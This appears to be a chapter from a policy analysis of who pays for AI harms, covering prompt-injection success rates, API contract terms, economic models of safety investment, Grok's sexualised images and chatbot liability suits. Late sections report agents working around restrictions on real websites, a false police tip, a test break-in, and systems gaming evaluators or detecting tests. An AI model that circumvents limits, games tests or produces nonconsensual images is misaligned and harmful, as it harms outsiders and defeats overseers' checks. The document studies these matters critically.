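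Gray Swan's results rank the models differently from its cheating test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker, gives each model's chance of succumbing at least once to 15 different attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best at 2.3%, with the Claude models close behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (64.7%) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%), which anyone can download and run, did far worse. A company that runs such a model on its own servers has to add its own protection, and can't rely on the developer to watch for attacks.

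Even the best of these scores leaves a business with a substantial risk. If each attack has the same independent chance of success, 2.3% over 15 attacks means about 0.16% per attack. An agent that meets 1,000 planted instructions in a year would then have a 79% chance of following at least one. Real attacks vary in quality, and Kolter notes that they have become much more sophisticated since attackers could simply tell a model to ignore its previous instructions. A seller can therefore truthfully advertise a very low attack success rate and still have good reason not to promise that an attack will never succeed. Some buyers may want a contract that pays them if one does.

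## Enterprise APIs: how contracts divide the cost

Under standard API contracts, the AI company does not compensate a business when an attack on its agent succeeds. The business also bears most of the other losses a model can cause, including those from wrong answers to its customers.

### A wrong answer about a bereavement fare

On November 11, 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved relatives, and its chatbot wrote that passengers could claim them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The same message linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduced fare six days later.

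After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund, so Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers replied that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Finally, the airline relied on its contract terms, but it never gave the tribunal a copy.

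Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fares, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02.

For this passenger, the airline's returned share was about 1.25, not counting staff time spent on the dispute. Across all the passengers the bot misled, the share was probably far lower, because few people would pursue C$650 for 15 months. If one in 20 did, it would be about 0.06.

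Nobody has established whether the chatbot had an outside supplier, or what that supplier paid. Rivers named no supplier, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the bot worked. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been a scripted program without a large language model. If an airline built the same bot today on a developer's API, the contract would determine how much of the C$812.02 the airline could recover from the developer.

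### What the standard terms cover

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, an airline probably could not pass any of the cost of a wrong answer on to Anthropic. Anthropic does not warrant that outputs are accurate, and the customer must evaluate whether they suit its purpose, with human review where appropriate. The customer must also tell its own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. Such a notice might help the airline in court, but it also makes the product less useful, because a support bot saves little work if passengers have to confirm its answers by telephone.

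If Anthropic owed the customer damages, the terms would limit them to the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. The terms also exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data. Suppose an airline pays $50,000 a year for the model, and its bot gives 1,000 passengers wrong information that costs them $650 each. If they all recover their money from the airline, it pays $650,000. The airline could get at most $50,000 of that back from Anthropic, or less than 8%, and only if it showed that Anthropic had breached the contract or some other duty.

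The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement is similar. OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects, but not that its content will be accurate, and the customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating the outputs. The agreement also caps liability at 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*, the newer version, dated January 1, 2026, keeps the 12-month cap.

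Both developers make a much stronger promise about intellectual property. If someone sues a business customer for copyright infringement over the model's output, the developer will defend the customer and pay any judgment. This promise is called an indemnity, and the 12-month cap does not apply to it. Google Cloud also covers copyright claims against its customers over the model's output or the data Google used to train it. The coverage includes the Gemini models, but only generally available versions.

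These indemnities have exceptions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses the protection if it ignored or switched off OpenAI's filtering and citation features, modified the output, or combined it with another company's product. OpenAI also excludes test versions of its services. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its model with other technology. Most deployers combine the model with their own software, so the two sides could disagree about what caused an infringement.

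The table shows who would pay for five kinds of loss under the published terms, using the 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement.

| Loss | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output infringes a copyright | Developer, without a cap | Developer, without a cap |
| A wrong answer misleads the deployer's customer | Deployer | Deployer |
| An agent makes a mistaken purchase | Deployer | Deployer |
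| The service does not match its documentation | Deployer | Developer, up to 12 months' fees |
| Someone sues the developer over the deployer's application | Deployer, if the claim concerns its data or a forbidden use | Deployer |

Under the last row, a deployer could have to pay even when the victim sues the AI company instead. If a passenger had sued OpenAI over an airline's chatbot, the airline would have had to defend OpenAI and cover the damages. The contract does not stop the passenger from suing OpenAI, and the section on product liability discusses such claims.

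Developers have some good reasons to treat copyright claims and wrong answers differently. A developer chooses its training data and can filter outputs that copy it, so it is probably the least-cost avoider of infringement. The harm from a wrong answer depends much more on the deployer. A false train time does little harm in a short story but a lot in a travel app, and the developer may not know which one it is supplying. If the developer paid for every wrong answer, deployers would have less reason to check them. But deployers cannot remove the model's tendency to make things up, and under the standard terms the developer pays almost nothing for the errors that result.

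Published terms are also a starting point for the largest customers. A bank that spends $20 million a year can probably negotiate better terms, while a start-up accepts them as written. Negotiated contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how often developers accept more of the risk.

For most deployers, the stronger threat is to leave. Anthropic lets a customer end the contract at any time. If the airline in the example switches to a competitor, Anthropic loses $50,000 in the first year, which is the most it could owe the airline in damages, and another $50,000 each year after that. A customer that has promised OpenAI a minimum level of spending has less leverage, because it generally has to pay that amount even if it stops using the service. To leave, a deployer also has to know that a competitor's model would have answered its customers' questions better.

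### What the developer can learn from a deployer's failures

The same contracts limit what developers can learn from a deployer's failures. Anthropic agrees not to train its models on business customers' inputs and outputs. OpenAI agrees not to use them to develop or improve its services unless the customer explicitly consents, and to delete them within 30 days after the contract ends, with some exceptions.

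Like Microsoft's promise to its Copilot customers, these promises are a selling point. The developer agrees to keep a deployer's prompts confidential and not to use the deployer's data to improve a model that the deployer's competitors also buy.

But the promises make some failures harder for the developer to find. Suppose 50 deployers each see the model invent a refund rule twice a month. Each treats it as a small fault in its own bot and adds a line to the bot's instructions. The developer could have seen 100 cases a month and changed the model, but it cannot collect them from customers' conversations for that purpose.

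Even reading the conversations would not always have helped, because an invented refund rule looks real to anyone who doesn't know the airline's policy. The deployer knows the policy and hears from the angry passenger.

OpenAI may still use customers' content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. This gives it more freedom to look for customers who use the model to write scam emails than to study the model's mistakes in an honest customer's product. It has to rely on its own tests and on what customers choose to report to find those mistakes. Both developers' contracts let them use any feedback a customer gives, but a deployer may prefer not to report a mistake because the report could embarrass it, serve as evidence against it or help competitors who use the same model.

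The developer is therefore likely to set p0 too low when it works out whether a fix would pay.

### How much safety the market buys

A safer model helps every deployer, so the developer could in theory charge more for it and profit from safety work even if it never pays a victim. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how far this is true.

The model has one developer and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with customer-service bots. Only the deployers pay for accidents, much as the standard contracts provide. The companies then act in this order:

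1. The developer decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each deployer bargains separately with the developer over its fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The deployers choose how much to sell, and their combined output determines prices.

Each company maximises its own profit and foresees how the others will respond. For each unit it sells, a deployer bears this cost, apart from the developer's fee:

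cost per unit = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the developer uses, including a baseline of 1 that it gets for free, and k is the amount the deployer adds. The expression k + n^ρ is the final level of safety training in the deployer's product. The first term of the formula, a, is the cost of production and of accidents that no amount of training would prevent. The second term is the cost of avoidable accidents, which falls as the companies add data. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the developer's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own data.

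Tsoy gives only formulas, so the numbers here are invented. Ten deployers sell products that are partial substitutes (γ = 0.5, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical) in a market of size M = 1,000. With a perfectly trained model, making one unit and running the model for it together cost half the highest price any customer would pay (a + w = 0.5, where w is the cost of running the model). The developer and each deployer have equal bargaining power (φ = 0.5). The accident cost b and the price of one data point are both 0.01, and everyone pays the same price for data. With β = 1, doubling the final level halves the cost of avoidable accidents. With ρ = 0.5, the value of the developer's data grows with the square root of its quantity, so 25 of its data points are worth 5 of a deployer's own.

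It is easiest to solve the model backwards, starting with the deployers. With these numbers, a deployer's profit falls by about 94.7 times any increase in its cost per unit. It therefore chooses k to minimise the sum of its accident costs and its training costs:

94.7 × 0.01 ÷ (k + √n) + 0.01 × k

The sum is smallest when (k + √n)² = 94.7, which makes the final level about 9.7. If the developer provides more, each deployer adds less.

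The developer knows that it can recover part of the money its work saves the deployers through its fees. Under a flat subscription with equal bargaining power, it gets half of the saving and stops at n = 6.25. Going on to n = 25 would take another 18.75 data points and save the ten deployers 2.5 each, or 25 in total. The industry as a whole would gain, but the developer would get back only 12.5 of the 18.75 it spent.

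A fee per token, the small unit of text by which many APIs charge, makes this worse. It raises the cost of each sale, so a deployer that pays it loses some business to rivals. The developer gets about 41% of the saving and stops at n = 4.1.

| | Developer's level (n) | Its value to each deployer (√n) | Added by each deployer (k) | Final level | Data points paid for by everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
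| Per-token fees | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 80 |
| Flat subscription | 6.3 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 78 |
| Developer's level that maximises industry profit | 25 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 9.7 | 71 |

In this example, the developer does too little, which wastes money because ten deployers each pay for work that the developer could have done once. The products are no less safe, since the final safety level is the same in every row. Tsoy describes this as a collective-action problem. The deployers would gladly pay the developer together for the extra work, but each negotiates alone, after the developer has already decided how much to do.

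With many more deployers, the developer's decision does affect safety. In this example, once there are at least 27, the developer finds it worthwhile to do so much safety work that the deployers add none. With 40 deployers, the developer brings the final safety level to about 6.7, while the best level for customers and companies combined would be about 7.9. The model's approximations are rougher in a market this large.

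### Competition among deployers

The deployers in the ten-firm example do more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. A deployer that cuts its accident costs can charge less and take business from the others. About three-quarters of its extra profit is profit its rivals lose. If the ten could agree on a level of safety work, they would choose about 4.9 instead of 9.7 and accept twice the cost of avoidable accidents.

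Customers benefit from this rivalry through lower prices. Tsoy's main measure of what is best overall is market welfare, which is the customers' gains from buying the products plus the companies' profits. In the example, market welfare is highest at a final level of about 9.4, so by this measure competition produces slightly too much safety.

But market welfare leaves out the harm from accidents that customers aren't compensated for. It would count what Air Canada paid Moffatt, but not the losses of passengers who never complained. An appendix adds this uncompensated harm to the calculation. If avoidable accidents cost customers as much as they cost deployers, and training could prevent all of the customers' harm, the best level would be about 12.9. The market's level of 9.7 is too low once uncompensated harm exceeds about 8% of what avoidable accidents cost deployers. When only one misled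 passenger in 20 gets any money, uncompensated harm is many times that threshold.

The model also assumes that all deployers are alike and that more safety data never makes a product less useful, so it doesn't fit a companion app that loses revenue when it becomes less clingy. Tsoy excludes catastrophic accidents, which might bankrupt a deployer before it had paid for them.

The assumption of a single developer may matter less. In another appendix, competition lowers developers' fees but doesn't change how much safety work they do, provided that switching between them is costly. The model also leaves out damage to the developer's reputation when a deployer's bot fails. Real developers do seem to care about their reputation for safety, since Anthropic advertised how well its agents resist planted instructions. If a developer could win customers that way, it would have another reason to invest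 in safety.

### Making the developer pay

Because the standard terms protect the developer so thoroughly, one obvious remedy is a law that makes it liable for accidents. In Tsoy's model, the effect of such a law depends on whether it increases the total amount paid for accidents or only changes who pays.

If the law makes the developer pay part of what deployers now pay for safety failures, no company does more safety work. The developer raises its fees by the amount it expects to pay, so every company makes the same profit as before. This result assumes that the developer and each deployer can negotiate both the fee and the deployer's safety work. A start-up that accepts a standard contract online cannot do that, so shifting the cost might have a larger effect in practice.

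A new legal liability for the developer has two opposing effects. It makes avoidable accidents more expensive, which gives the developer more reason to prevent them. But it also makes the product less profitable, so the companies sell less of it and have less reason to invest in it. In the ten-deployer example, a new liability for avoidable accidents, equal to the deployers' own cost from them, would raise the final level from 9.7 to about 13.8. A new liability of 0.02 per unit for accidents that no training can prevent would lower it to about 9.5. A law that makes developers pay for failures they can fix is therefore more likely to improve safety than one that charges them for every bad outcome.

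A regulator could instead set a minimum level of safety. In Tsoy's model, a minimum never reduces safety work, though one that is too strict can make deployers give up AI or drive the developer out of the market. In the example, a minimum for the deployers' finished products has no effect until it exceeds 9.7, the level they already reach. Requiring the developer to reach n = 25 would leave the products exactly as safe and save the industry money, but at the developer's expense.

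Similarly, the effect of a subsidy depends on who receives it. If the government paid half of the developer's safety costs under subscription fees, the developer would raise its safety level from 6.25 to 25, but the final level would stay at 9.7. If the government paid half of the deployers' safety costs, the final level would rise to about 13.8, and the developer would cut its own level to about 1.6 because its work would save the deployers less. A regulator in such a market should therefore subsidize the deployers if it wants safer products, or the developer if it wants to stop the deployers from duplicating work.

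### When a weak rule makes products less safe

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an earlier model with less encouraging results about regulating deployers. In it, one developer and one deployer agree in advance how to split their revenue. The developer sets an initial safety level, and the deployer can then raise it. Revenue rises in proportion to the final safety level, and each company's cost rises with the square of its own contribution.

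In the paper's simplest example, the revenue equals the final level and each company's cost equals the square of its contribution. If the developer and deployer split the revenue equally and there is no regulation, each contributes 0.25, for a final level of 0.5. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the deployer's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below its current level. This lets the developer stop contributing. Without the rule, if the developer contributed nothing, the deployer would stop at 0.25 and the developer's revenue would halve. With the rule, the deployer has to reach 0.49 alone. Each company collects 0.245, but the developer spends nothing and the deployer spends 0.240. The product ends up slightly less safe than before, and the deployer loses nearly all its profit.

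With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety in this way, and one near the bottom of that range cuts it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak rule backfires under any revenue split unless one company takes everything. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer takes a larger share.

Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies would like to agree to this without a regulator, but each would be tempted to do less than it promised. This gives companies a selfish reason to ask for regulation, as some AI developers have done.

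Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and less detailed treatment of competition and bargaining. The timing of the fee probably matters too. In Tsoy's model, the fee is set after the developer's safety work, so a developer that does less leaves its customers with higher costs and can charge them less. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share is fixed before that work, so the developer loses nothing when the deployer has to spend more.

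Real contracts could resemble either model. Anthropic can change its published API prices on 30 days' notice, so it could charge more for a safer AI model once deployers had seen how well it worked. An app maker that has promised a developer a fixed percentage of its revenue is closer to the deployer in Laufer and colleagues' example. In that case, a regulator who sets a minimum safety level only for the app maker should first find out how safe its product already is. A minimum at or above the product's current level cannot backfire in either model unless it is so strict that the companies abandon the product.

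## Harm to people who are not customers

A deployer that dislikes a model can switch to another developer, and a user can cancel a subscription. Someone harmed by another person's use of an AI product can do neither, because they have no contract with the company that supplies it.

The customer may also want the harmful output. Suppose 1,000 scammers each pay $20 a month for a chatbot that writes their emails, and each steals $50,000 a year with its help. If the developer could stop all of this theft by making the model refuse, at no cost beyond the lost subscriptions, victims would save $50 million a year and the developer would lose $240,000. To break even, the developer would have to bear $240,000 ÷ $50 million, or about 0.5%, of the victims' losses. It may bear less than that, because hardly any victims will find the scammer and then learn which chatbot wrote the email. Refusing also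 prevents less theft if the scammers can switch to a competitor.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded. In December 2025 xAI added Grok's image editor to X, the social network it owned. Anyone with an account could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

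Such requests surged after December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. By comparison, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people held 43,000 videos at its peak.

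The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it wrong by about a fifth. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the estimate includes pictures made from a text prompt alone, which may not show a real person.

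Some of the women were famous, and others were ordinary users of X. Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that this can also happen to people who have no account, because someone else can post a photograph of them or their child. Leaving X would not have protected the women, and might have made it harder for them to find the images.

Meanwhile, X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that four days in early January had brought the highest engagement in the network's history. *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, reports that average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same part of December. The images may explain only part of this growth, since Musk was also promoting a new model and news coverage must have made people curious. Still, these figures show no sign that customers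 punished the company.

xAI also had warnings and a known remedy. Siddiqui and colleagues report that safety teams at X repeatedly told management that the tools could produce illegal images. A person who worked on the image generator estimated that, from the spring of 2025, Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress someone. The largest AI companies typically already had strict limits on such edits. But Musk was pressing staff to raise "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok, and the team responsible for preventing major harms had two or three members for most of the year. The fix was probably cheap, and its ΔR in the formula was probably negative.

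Some officials go further and allege that the company wanted the scandal. CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) reports that Paris prosecutors passed their suspicion on to American authorities. Musk has said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that if a user tricks it into doing so, the company fixes the bug immediately.

### Which pressure changed Grok

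Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X about the images on January 5 (Ofcom, 2026). Three days later, amid a public outcry, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but it gave people who still wanted them a reason to subscribe. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*.

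Malaysia and Indonesia then blocked Grok, and on January 12 Ofcom opened a formal investigation. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to have the site blocked in Britain. Within days, X announced that it would stop people from making images of real people in revealing clothing "in jurisdictions where such content is illegal". The Washington Post's reporters found that people in the United States could still make such images in the separate Grok app.

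Public outcry, press coverage and official threats all came within the same two weeks, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. But X's own wording suggests that the law mattered, because the company restricted such pictures only where they were illegal. They harm women just as much in countries that have not banned them.

The threat of a penalty has so far done more than any actual penalty. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated in October, was still open after nine months. Ofcom found that some unverified accounts could reach pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as the regulator raised it. The problem that prompted the investigation was more persistent. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said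 the subjects had not consented.

The European Commission has not finished its investigation either. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that European law already required X to assess the risks of its service, but X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. If a company can decide which of its products to assess, it can leave out the one most likely to cause harm.

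New laws are more specific, banning AI tools for undressing people. The EU's ban took effect in early December 2026. Minnesota's began in August, with fines of up to $500,000 each. TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* reports that xAI went to court to stop Minnesota's ban.

Women depicted in such images have also sued. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California let their proposed class action go ahead there.

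Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX under consumer protection law in November 2026. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) quotes Virginia's complaint that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* presents the case as one about "the millions of Virginians who maintain accounts on X", whom it says the company misled about safety. A victim who never opened an account is harder to describe as a misled consumer. Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful practice, which fits such a victim better.

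The size of any penalty will depend on how many violations the courts count. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Oregon law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, and that the state wants the court to count every misleading assurance, omission and unfair tactic as a separate violation. Ten violations would cost at most $250,000, a negligible sum for a company of this size, while ten thousand would cost up to $250 million.

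The company blames users who deliberately got around its safeguards, and in July it sued one of them (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). Someone who makes such images of a child deserves the blame, and suing may deter others. But many users are anonymous or have little money, and the company would have to pursue them one at a time. A single change to the model can stop millions of requests, so the developer is the least-cost avoider, however guilty the user is.

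Researchers could measure all this only because Grok posted its images in public. Nobody outside the company can count the images people make privately in the app. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that sexual images made without consent are a well-documented harm of AI, but that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe it is. It describes evidence on AI risks in general as slow to emerge and difficult to assess. A harm that is spread thinly over many people, or that appears years later, is therefore unlikely to produce even the kind of pressure X faced in January.

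### False statements about named people

A chatbot can also harm an outsider by making something up about them. The customer reads the false statement, and the person it describes may never hear of it.

In 2023 a journalist received an answer from ChatGPT falsely stating that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The journalist checked the claim and never published it. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI warned that ChatGPT could be wrong. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he could recover damages. OpenAI had addressed its warnings to users, but they helped defeat the claim of Walters, who was not relying on ChatGPT.

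Meta settled a similar case. Its chatbot had falsely linked Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Starbuck sued in April 2025, and by August Meta had agreed to take him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google over false statements by its models. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, also sued Google over an AI-written search summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the firm. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts because of the summary. By the end of 2025 neither Google case had reached a verdict, and no American court had awarded damages for a chatbot's false statement about someone.

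These plaintiffs were unusually well placed to complain, because Starbuck had a large following and Wolf River could point to lost contracts. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about 50 job applicants and it invents a fraud conviction for one of them. The applicant doesn't get an interview, assumes that someone else was better qualified, and applies elsewhere. The employer is satisfied because the tool saved an afternoon of work. The developer's returned share is zero, and it receives no complaint that might help it find the error.

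### Agents on other people's websites

Grok's users asked for the images they got. Agents can harm outsiders when nobody has asked for anything of the kind.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. Claude did this both in tests and in the company's own use of the model. In most cases it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

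In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But detecting and reporting it took two months, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

A false tip from an AI agent can look like any other false tip, so the police had little chance of tracing it to Anthropic themselves. Such harm can be even harder to notice when it is spread across many organisations. If agents sent one useless form a month to each of 1,000 public offices, and each form took 20 minutes to deal with, they would waste more than 330 hours of staff time a month, but no single office would have a reason to investigate.

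Most of the damage to Anthropic came from the publicity after it disclosed the incidents. A company that cared only about avoiding that damage would have been better off not looking for incidents, like the British banks that kept no central record of complaints.

The Hugging Face break-in happened in the same month, during a test at OpenAI.

### Whether internal use gets weaker safeguards

Developers may be less careful with internal use than with the products they sell, partly because no buyer compares their internal safeguards with a competitor's. Employees may also use a new model before outsiders have examined it, and testers sometimes switch safeguards off, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra.

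However, a developer can read every log of its own agents' work, while its contracts limit what it can do with business customers' data. An agent that damages the developer's code or corrupts its research also harms the developer directly. This gives the developer a reason to protect its own systems, but much less reason to protect outside systems such as a police website.

The July incidents prove that some internal safeguards were too weak, but not that they were weaker than the safeguards on products. Customers' agents may be sending false tips too, with nobody checking. Establishing a difference would require comparing how often agents take unintended actions in each setting, on similar tasks and with equally thorough monitoring.

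Internal failures can be cheap to contain once the company knows about them. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes the tests less realistic but loses no sales. It could hardly do the same to a paid web-browsing agent, because customers would leave. The suspension is also a workaround, since a model that tends to get around restrictions will still do so when someone reconnects it.

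### Losses larger than the company

A large enough accident would make even a big developer judgment-proof, or unable to pay the damages it owed. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-10,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the developer can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million a year and its returned share cannot exceed 0.01. If it could halve the risk for $20 million a year, the public would avoid $50 million of expected harm, but the developer would save only $500,000 and would not pay for the fix without some other reason.

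In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to use liability anyway. Some accidents do limited damage but show that the developer was risking a catastrophe. In those cases, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have happened, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has the money.

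In the example, suppose the same weakness also causes a smaller accident about once every ten years. The developer escapes paying for $99 million of expected harm a year, so the court would add $990 million to the damages for each smaller accident, which the developer can afford. If the $20 million fix halved the chance of both kinds of accident, it would now save the developer about $50 million a year, so the developer would have a good reason to buy it.

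This would require a considerable change in the law. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would allow them when the behaviour was neither. The Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the smaller accident did $5 million of damage, an extra $990 million in punitive damages would be 198 times that.

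The court would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the true risk in the example were 1 in 100,000, the developer would pay about ten times too much. The method also depends on a near miss happening before the catastrophe and on somebody noticing it. A company facing $990 million in damages would have a strong reason to keep quiet about a near miss.

Liability might still be worth having for risks that give warnings. A court's estimate of the danger could be off by a factor of ten and still be closer to the truth than the 1% of the harm the developer would otherwise bear.

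In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) raises a more basic objection to relying on the rules for ordinary products, which assume that a company builds something, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This is adequate for a car, because a faulty brake line endangers the public only when the car is on the road. But an advanced AI system might escape its developer's control during testing, before anyone has decided to sell it. OpenAI's July incident was a small example of a test causing harm.

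Korzekwa also argues that tests cannot reliably establish whether a finished system is safe. In one experiment, people rated a simulated robot on how well it grasped objects, and the robot learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the object. In another, simulated organisms evolved to recognise when a researcher was testing them and to stop reproducing during the tests. Both systems were simple, but Bengio and colleagues report that it has since become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

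Korzekwa thinks product rules may be useful as part of a wider approach. Some of the criticism also doesn't apply to Weil's proposal, because a victim can sue for negligence whether or not the developer has sold anything. But liability makes a developer compare the cost of a risk with the cost of reducing it. If a developer's models behave better in tests than in real use, it will underestimate the risk and spend too little on reducing it, even when it expects to pay for all the harm. Korzekwa therefore wants policies that treat the danger to the public as beginning during development, and that do not assume anyone can verify that a highly capable system is safe.

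## Product liability: when courts return the cost to the designer

Product liability law makes a company pay for injuries caused by defects in its product, even if the victim has no contract with the company. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces this rule to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an American case from the early twentieth century. Before that case, only the dealership could sue the manufacturer over a defective car; afterwards, the driver or a pedestrian hit by the car could sue too.

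Such a lawsuit can therefore raise the returned share for both users and third parties. But product liability mostly covers bodily injury and property damage. A wrong answer about a refund, a mistaken purchase or flattery about a bad business plan usually costs the victim only money, so product liability tends not to cover it. The lawsuits against AI companies mostly concern deaths, injuries and mental breakdowns, often after months of conversation.

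### Negligence, strict liability and defects

In a negligence claim, the victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and harmed them as a result. Under strict liability, the victim has to show that the product was defective, and the company cannot avoid liability by proving that it was careful.

Strict liability first developed for manufacturing defects, which are faults in single items, such as a hairline crack that makes a Coca-Cola bottle explode. A design defect is a danger in the design itself, so every copy of the product has it. Sharkey explains that most American courts now decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits. A more demanding test, which few courts have adopted, requires the victim to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the risk. Besides manufacturing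 and design defects, victims can claim that the company failed to warn people about a danger that wasn't obvious.

Weighing risks against benefits is close to using the formula with s set to 1. Suppose a companion app could pause conversations that run past 2 a.m., and that this change would cost $1 million and prevent $5 million of injuries. A court could find the app without the pause defective even if shorter conversations would lose the company $10 million of revenue, because the court would consider what users lose from the pause, which may be much less than what the company loses.

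Plaintiffs usually combine these claims. Matthew and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they claim design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they also argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, which is an older test for a defect.

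### Why plaintiffs attack the design

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died after a series of conversations with ChatGPT. His father told KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" (an ancient Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He believes the chatbot convinced his son that someone with such a character was bound to suffer. If ChatGPT did harm Mathias, it did so through repetition, and a lawyer could not build much of a case on one message containing the word "flourishing".

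The plaintiffs therefore blame features that shape every conversation. A petition in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) alleges that OpenAI fostered dependency through a memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", human-like mannerisms, flattery, pressure to keep talking, and constant availability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia complained that Character.AI did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems, and did not let them exclude indecent content.

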